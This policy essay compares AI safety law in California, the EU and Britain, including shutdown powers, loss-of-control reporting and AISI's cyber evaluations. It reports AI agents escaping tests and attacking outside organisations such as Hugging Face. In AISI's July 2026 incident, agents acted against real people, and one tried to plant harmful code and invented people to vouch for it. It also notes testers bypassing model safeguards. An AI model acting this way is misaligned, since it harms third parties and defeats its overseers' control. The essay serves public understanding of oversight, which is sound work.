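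The group's main remedy was transparency, because developers do not always volunteer information about their safety practices, their tests or the effects of their products. It also wanted outside evaluation, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Jackson (2025) explains in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* that the group shared Newsom's doubt about relying on size alone and suggested in its report that regulators also consider a model's measured risks and how widely people use it. Jackson adds that developers may resist giving evaluators the access they need, and that METR complained of "limited access" in one of its 2024 evaluations.

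### The law of 2025

Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Private groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, again sponsored the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it.

The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon, an unsupervised crime by the model or its escape from control. These large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

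| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who was covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Required, plus reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Published by the company, which must follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No duty |
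| Outside audit | Yearly | No duty |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No restriction |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the computing cost of training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

The law thus took disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection from the experts' report, but not compulsory outside evaluation. The new bill had also moved far from the old one on shutdowns. According to a July analysis by the California Assembly (2025), a draft would have required developers only to disclose whether they could switch a model off, not to have that ability.

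Newsom also dropped his objection to regulating models by size. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from the bill he had vetoed and added a revenue threshold, so it constrains a small company with a dangerous specialised model even less than that bill did. He could reasonably defend this, because a disclosure law offers no assurance that the danger is under control and so creates less of the false security he had worried about. Casper and colleagues' case for adopting process rules early applies to SB 53. The law's definition of a covered model also counts computing used for later training, which deals with Ball's complaint about reasoning models.

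According to the Governor of California (2025), the law also requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year. This fits Collingridge's preference for rules that can be corrected, although the legislature still has to act on the recommendations.

### Has SB 53 worked?

There is little public evidence that California's *SB 53* has changed how AI companies behave. The companies published frameworks, but the largest had already been doing so voluntarily. The law exempts incident reports from the public records law, and the state does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of them until 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many reports companies have filed, or whether the duty to file has made anyone more careful.

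The attacks of 2026 exposed a gap in the law's reporting rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that a reportable incident must in most cases involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. A model that breaks out of a test and hacks another company may not qualify. SB 1047's broader definition included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

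On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over that attack and related incidents. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which depends on an AI statute. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had disclosed fewer cases publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

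The suit gives some support to people who think existing law can deal with AI, since the state could investigate and sue without a special statute. But the state sued four months after the attack, and the court can now do more about OpenAI's future conduct than about the 80 incidents. The suit is not evidence that SB 53 works. If anything, the number of incidents suggests how much a disclosure law can miss when it defines an incident narrowly.

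California also has a financial reason to go easy on the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that AI brought $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state still sued OpenAI, which is evidence against simple regulatory capture.

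### Similar laws elsewhere

In May 2026 the Governor of California (2026) claimed that other states had modelled laws on SB 53. This is partly true of New York. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, but Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law that also provides for audits, a duty California gave up in 2024. So far these states have imposed broadly similar rules on companies, although supporters of a federal override predict a patchwork of conflicting ones.

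### Auditors and a kill switch

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who would check AI companies' work. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations to assess the safety of AI systems, and has much in common with Ball's plan for licensed private regulators. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law by itself requires a frontier developer to give an auditor access.

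On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to propose how to do that. He also asked them for a way to switch off dangerous models, another idea from the bill he had vetoed. CalMatters attributes his change of mind to public alarm after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. He is also likely to run for president in 2028, and President Trump's opposition to regulation gave him something to campaign against.

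The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the emergency services office and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, who had signed Bommasani's 2024 appeal for evidence-based policy. Newsom presented the report in Washington on 18 November and called it a template for federal law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The main change, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), is that the state, rather than the companies, would write the baseline safety standards. Outside evaluators would check compliance during training, development and release.

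Under the proposed emergency power, officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, lift the order when the danger passed and investigate afterwards. These limits partly address the worry about giving a government too much power over AI. A harder problem is that a shutdown order is useless if a model has already copied itself to computers its developer does not control. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the report would therefore make companies test their shutdown plans against that possibility. Wiblin,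 who strongly supports the plan, presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers in AI safety.

The report's boldest proposal concerns recursive self-improvement. Companies would tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. If the risk became unacceptable, the state could cap that share. Wiblin points out that the law would have to define AI research carefully, or companies would relabel it. Even then, a company that doubled its computing power could double the amount its AI systems use for research without breaching the cap.

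Other recommendations deal with the weaknesses of SB 53. Companies would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one, and the usual deadline would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The state would license auditors and could withdraw their licences. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The report suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies, so that auditors would not have to please clients to get more work. This would address the credit-rating problem more directly than Ball's collective penalty.

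California would still need people to judge the auditors. It has relied mainly on professors working for a few months at a time, and its emergency services office is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. Wiblin, who wants the law soon, acknowledges there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth.

None of these recommendations binds anyone until the legislature acts. CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that in September neither candidate to succeed Newsom would commit to his measures. After winning the election, the Democrat Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes his statement: "The companies building this technology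 do not get to grade their own safety." Wiblin noticed that Becerra named standards, verification, incident reports and shutdowns, but not the cap on self-improvement.

Newsom did not want to wait for him. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators return on 7 December, which would give them about two weeks to meet that deadline.

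How soon a cap takes effect depends on the procedure legislators choose. Wiblin explains that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgent one could apply immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold that many seats, though a few defections could force them to weaken the bill. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin fears that AI systems could be doing nearly all the work of building their successors by the summer of 2027. That forecast may well be wrong, but if it is right, only the two faster routes would put a cap in place beforehand. Companies could still delay the cap by arguing in court that it regulates speech, or conduct outside California.

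## The European Union, which legislated early

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The EU was still negotiating the law when the technology changed, so the act is a good test of what happens when a government writes rules early.

Ursula von der Leyen had promised legislation on AI's "human and ethical implications" before she became the Commission's president in 2019. Her officials adapted the proposal from product-safety law, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains. A regulator can judge how dangerous a lift or a toy is in its intended use, and the Commission treated AI the same way. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes four classes of use, ranging from those the law leaves alone, such as spam filters, to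 those it forbids. Most of the duties fell on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants.

A model that can write poems, computer code and medical advice has no single purpose to classify. The proposal put no duties on the companies that built such models.

### A redesign during the negotiations

In 2021 the Future of Life Institute noticed the omission and asked the EU to cover general-purpose systems. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, which represents the member governments, suggested rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. According to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, the rules would have applied to these models regardless of how people used them.

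ChatGPT made the omission hard to defend. In a 2023 report from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, more than 50 signatories argued that some harms occur while a company builds a model, such as by violating people's privacy to collect training data, and that rules on later uses cannot prevent them. In June of that year the European Parliament approved a text with duties for providers of every foundation model.

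American companies had lobbied throughout to weaken the law, but two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, seem to have had more influence near the end. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who part-owned and advised Mistral, helped organise a letter in which more than 150 executives warned that Parliament's text would make Europe fall behind the United States. In October he said the Act could "kill" Mistral.

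The talks broke down on 9 November 2023. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), several governments objected to any rules on foundation models at a meeting that Parliament's representatives reportedly ended two hours early. France had proposed rules on models 18 months earlier but now opposed them. It then joined Germany and Italy in proposing that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* quotes the three countries' view that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself".

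The three governments were right that small companies may struggle with paperwork that Google could easily handle. But a start-up that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model usually cannot inspect how the developer trained it. If only the start-up had legal duties, it would be responsible for dangers it could not see or fix. Quite a few experts opposed the plan, and Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that a group of them wrote to the German government on 28 November to warn against dropping foundation models from the Act.

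According to IAPP, Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December after more than 22 hours of talks on general-purpose AI. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it, comply with copyright law and summarise the training data. Developers of the most powerful models would have further duties. Parliament secured these binding duties instead of the non-binding code that the Commission had suggested for those models in November, and the governments avoided strict duties for every model.

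### From a number to a set of duties

The Act came into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models work in steps:

1. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.
2. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will.
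3. The developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than the figure suggests, and the Commission decides.
4. The Commission can also put a smaller model in this class, using evidence such as its number of users. A panel of scientists can prompt it to do so with an alert, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* says needs a simple majority.
5. The developer of a model in this class must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering.

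The law does not say in any detail how to do these things. A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns the duties into procedures:

| Duty in the Act | Main procedures in the Code |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Test it before release, normally with independent outside evaluators as well |
| Assess and reduce risks | Write a safety framework, define levels of risk in advance, and go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable |
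| Report serious incidents | Send a first report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Secure the model | Protect its parameters against outside thieves, insiders and the model's own attempts to copy itself out |

Every company that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and the autonomous improvement of AI systems among the possible causes. Eight years after the Asilomar principles, a government had included self-improvement in a procedure that companies had a legal reason to follow.

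Companies still define their own levels of risk and judge which are acceptable, much as they do under California's SB 53. They can also skip outside evaluation if they search for a qualified evaluator and find none, or if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. The first exception could matter a good deal while evaluators are scarce.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, chose independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. The leaders of the safety chapter included Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, whose 2023 paper had proposed safety standards for frontier models.

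Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had opposed rules on models two years earlier. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's underlying duties apply to Meta too. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that companies outside the Code can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information.

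### A small office

As the AI Office prepared to enforce these rules, its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In October 2026, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express) put the whole office at around 125. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

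The office relies on outsiders for much of the rest. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, including tests for loss of control. The Commission appointed the office's 60-member scientific panel in June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply and only two months before it could enforce them (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)).

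Most of the panel's members are academics, but the private bodies that first raised long-term risk are well represented. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the chair, was the first executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The European Commission's list also includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the evaluator Apollo Research. Bengio and Anderljung are on it too, and may have to advise on whether procedures they helped to write are working. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and a panel without these people would know less, but the EU has taken its understanding of loss of control from the people who set the agenda.

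Even a much larger staff could not have tested a model without access to it. La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, because the American government had severely restricted the model's distribution abroad. The Act now lets the Commission demand access from a company, but it gives the Commission no power over that company's government.

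### The first requests

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market. Newsom's advisers were still proposing that power for California that November. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

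The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August and describes the requests as legally binding. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

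The AI Office faced a harder case after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models attacked three other organisations in the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

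In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined anyone over the attacks.

Any such case will depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, because the attacks happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say the exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission replies that it can enforce the law from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's market.

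The article on systemic risk gives the Commission an argument, because it requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale. A company would also find it harder to claim the exemption for a model it was already selling, and Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, then the company's flagship. But a court could reasonably decide that a specific exemption limits a general duty. The exemption suits ordinary products, since a lift that fails in the factory does not usually hurt anyone outside. The EU is still dealing with this consequence of its 2021 choice to start from product-safety law.

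The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. An EU official told AFP that Europe might be reluctant to use its full powers because it depends on American technology.

### What the Omnibus postponed

The rules on high-risk uses, which made up most of the 2021 proposal, were due to apply from August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

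The main reason was that the technical standards were late. The Act requires, for instance, that high-risk systems be accurate and robust, and standards bodies must define what this means for a hiring tool or a medical device. Without their work, companies would have had to guess how to comply. In September 2025, Virkkunen still opposed a delay and pressed the standards bodies to finish, according to *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission proposed a delay two months later.

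The Omnibus did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. The rules for these models, which negotiators had added in a hurry in 2023, therefore took effect before most of the rules the Commission had planned from the start. They were easier to put into practice because they covered few companies and one group of experts could write the Code in less than a year. The high-risk rules apply in hospitals, banks, schools and police forces, and every country needs authorities to enforce them.

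The amendments also extended the AI Office's supervision to products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and to AI within the largest online platforms.

### How the threshold has aged

If early rules go out of date quickly, this should be clearest in the Act's one precise number, its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. When negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, GPT-4 and very few other models exceeded it. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had identified more than 30 models above it, many of them no longer near the frontier.

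That September, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model that OpenAI had released about five months before GPT-5. OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training, which at the time improved a model more than spending the same amount of compute on a larger initial run. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5. This makes Newsom's complaint that size is a poor measure of danger look stronger than it did when he vetoed SB 1047.

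The EU largely avoided this problem because its computing threshold was low. Both models were very probably above it, and the Act also counts computing used in later training. It does not count the computing a model uses while answering questions, which can also improve its answers.

Efficiency will be harder to escape. Ball's estimate of a 400 percent yearly improvement means that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a fifth each year. After t years, an ability that once took C₀ operations would take

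$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{5^t}.$$

If the number of operations needed for a given ability fell fivefold each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in December 2023 would take 8 × 10²² three years later, which is below the 10²³ at which the Commission treats a model as general-purpose. If the number fell threefold each year, the ability would take about 3.7 × 10²³, still far below the threshold for systemic risk.

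How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. It still covers the frontier models, whose abilities are most likely to surprise their developers, along with a growing number of ordinary ones. It would no longer cover every model that can do what GPT-4 did, but few people now think those abilities threaten society. The danger will come when models with today's more worrying abilities can be trained with less compute than the threshold. At Ball's rate, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations to train in 2026 would take fewer than 10²⁵ in just under three years.

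The Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law. The Commission can also impose the extra duties on a dangerous small model or exempt a harmless large one. Each decision about a model requires somebody to understand it, so an outdated threshold adds work for an office that is already short of staff.

### Too early, or ready in time

On one reading, the EU legislated too soon. It regulated uses just before general-purpose models became the main concern, had to redesign the law during negotiations, and later postponed much of the original design because the standards were unfinished. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* quotes Virkkunen as saying that "Europe anticipated this development". That fairly describes the December 2023 deal, which came well before the agents of 2026, but not the 2021 proposal.

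On the other reading, the unfinished law was useful because negotiators could add to it. They agreed on rules for frontier models about a year after ChatGPT appeared. The original proposal took a little over three years to become law. At the same speed, a new proposal published on the day of ChatGPT's release would have come into force around March 2026, with enforcement two years later. A shorter law might have passed faster, but the Commission would still have had to draft it first. The duties for frontier models in fact applied five months before SB 53 took effect in California.

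The timing supports the second reading, but the EU was also lucky. It discovered its mistake while the law was still a draft, before any company had spent money complying with the wrong rules. If the talks had ended in the summer of 2022, adding rules for models would have required an amendment. The EU amended the Act through the Omnibus in less than nine months, but the main change was to give businesses more time. Closing the gap that Benifei sees in the testing rules would instead impose new duties on companies, and a similar attempt in 2023 nearly stopped the whole law.

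## Britain, which built expertise before law

Britain began by hiring experts, whereas the EU gained legal powers over frontier models before it had many people who could use those powers. By the end of 2026 Britain had one of the most experienced teams of government AI testers in the world, but no law required companies to give the team access to their models.

### From a light touch to a taskforce

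On 29 March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a policy paper that proposed no new AI law or regulator. Existing authorities, such as those for competition and workplace safety, would apply five broad principles in their own fields. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier, and the Future of Life Institute had just called for a pause.

Within a month the government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models. Ministers modelled it on the team that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and at first they talked as much about building up British AI as about its dangers. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. In June he made Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had just argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI". The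 taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit that November.

In a speech shortly before the summit, Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, but he also said that companies should not mark their own homework. His answer was for the government to build its own ability to test models. This corresponds to the choice in the earlier worked example to wait but pay for experts.

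Many of Hogarth's advisers came from the private bodies that had set the agenda. The taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who ran a non-profit working on the control of advanced AI, as well as the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The Center for AI Safety and the team that later became METR were among the taskforce's first partners. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models.

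That September, Politico reported that several of the people and groups involved had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that had funded much of the research on AI catastrophe. In October, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the government had marginalised the workers and communities AI was already affecting.

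The complaint about who advised the government is fair, though the government had few experts of its own. By Hogarth's account, his department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived. Showing that the advisers determined the policy is harder. Many people who feared a catastrophe wanted licences or a pause and got neither. The companies got a tester they could refuse, which surely suited them, but the government had decided against legislation in March, before the taskforce existed.

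Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work, so the institute addressed even fewer of the concerns critics had raised in 2023.

### Hiring people who could have worked elsewhere

In 2025, AISI advertised research jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but much less than a leading AI company pays. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) nevertheless credits the institute with drawing top technical people into government. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. The work itself presumably makes up partly for the lower pay, since few other employers let researchers examine unreleased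 models from several competing companies.

In February 2024 AISI reported that 23 researchers had joined since October, and by May it had more than 30. A year later it had over 100 technical staff. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts AISI's budget at eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year. That would make AISI's budget roughly $80 million. The autumn 2026 budget added £500 million, but AISI shares this with cyber defence for schools, hospitals and councils, among other things.

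AISI also needs computers to test models. According to AI Tech Connect, a technology site, it at first relied on connections that the laboratories provided and a small cluster of its own, then moved much of its research to Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened in 2025. Its staff can run experiments there on open models without a developer watching, but the supercomputer does not help them with closed models, whose parameters companies keep on their own machines.

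AISI negotiates access to those models. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and can get more access than customers do. In its cyber tests, for instance, the developers let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. With the filters on, the institute would learn how well they work but not what the model itself can do.

AISI also funds outside research. It has offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on making society more resilient to AI. In February 2026, the first 60 projects were chosen for a £27 million fund that it runs with Anthropic and other partners. The fund supports research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The partners contribute money that the state would otherwise have to provide, but this means AISI depends on Anthropic, whose models it tests, for funding as well as access.

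### Access by permission

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised Sunak early access to their models in June 2023. AISI began testing some systems before release that winter, but in April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major laboratory to have allowed this. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, said at the time that pre-release testing was a nice idea but hard to implement. Companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a problem.

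These difficulties seem to have been mostly practical. By the end of 2024 the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release.

The dispute of September 2026 was more serious because this time the obstacle was reportedly the American government, not the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House had asked the laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. By 12 October it was testing models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

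A British law would only partly solve this problem. It could require any company that sells a model in Britain to submit it for testing first. But if Washington told the company not to, the company would have to break one country's rules or stay out of the British market, which is much smaller than the American one. The EU's cybersecurity agency ran into the same difficulty with Mythos. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access and do more to develop British auditing firms and research on verification. That would make AISI more useful to British companies, but the auditors would also need access to the models.

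### What the tests found

AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, when it published its first report on trends. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 10 percent two years before. Testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but finding a universal bypass took them several hours, up from minutes a few model generations earlier.

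Performance on individual tasks is weak evidence of whether a model could carry out a whole attack, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must take over without help. One of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's new model became the first to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

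| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 32 steps, undefended | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower", modelled on industrial systems | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| "Zero Energy", with automated defences | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
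| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

If two equally good models made only ten attempts each and succeeded nine times between them, chance alone would produce a gap of 3 against 6 or wider about 37 percent of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

To follow progress over time, the institute estimates how long a task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. If that length doubles every D months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

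$$2^{t/D}.$$

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8 times at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks of about 16 minutes, so the best model a year later would manage 45 minutes on the first estimate and 94 on the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and that the institute did not know whether this was a new, faster trend or a single jump.

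The estimate is fairly robust to leaving out any one of the earlier models, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they can't show how far its ability exceeds what they require.

AISI then built a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. It spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for the newer model.

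The result needs several qualifications. The models' safeguards were off, no security staff were watching, and the network was small and unlike most companies' systems. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error started the models further inside the network than AISI had intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same test every time, so the error does not explain the difference between models.

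Findings like these are also useful outside the AI companies. After the December result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any cyber-risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If that holds, a model with similar cyber abilities will be available to download without safeguards about half a year after a company releases a closed model with them, so everyone else has about that long to act on such advice.

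### The institute's own accident

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents live internet access to download tools. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

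In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm, but admitted that the margin of safety was sometimes narrow and depended on people being alert.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of its 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

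AISI blamed several of its own decisions. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, though agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some that they could not, but nobody had told the agents what they could do on the open internet. AISI also had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. The security team found out on the fourth day, when its general monitoring detected unusual traffic, and stopped everything within about an hour.

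Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspect such incidents were a stunt to advertise how powerful the models are. That is hard to believe of AISI, which had little to gain from publishing a list of its own errors.

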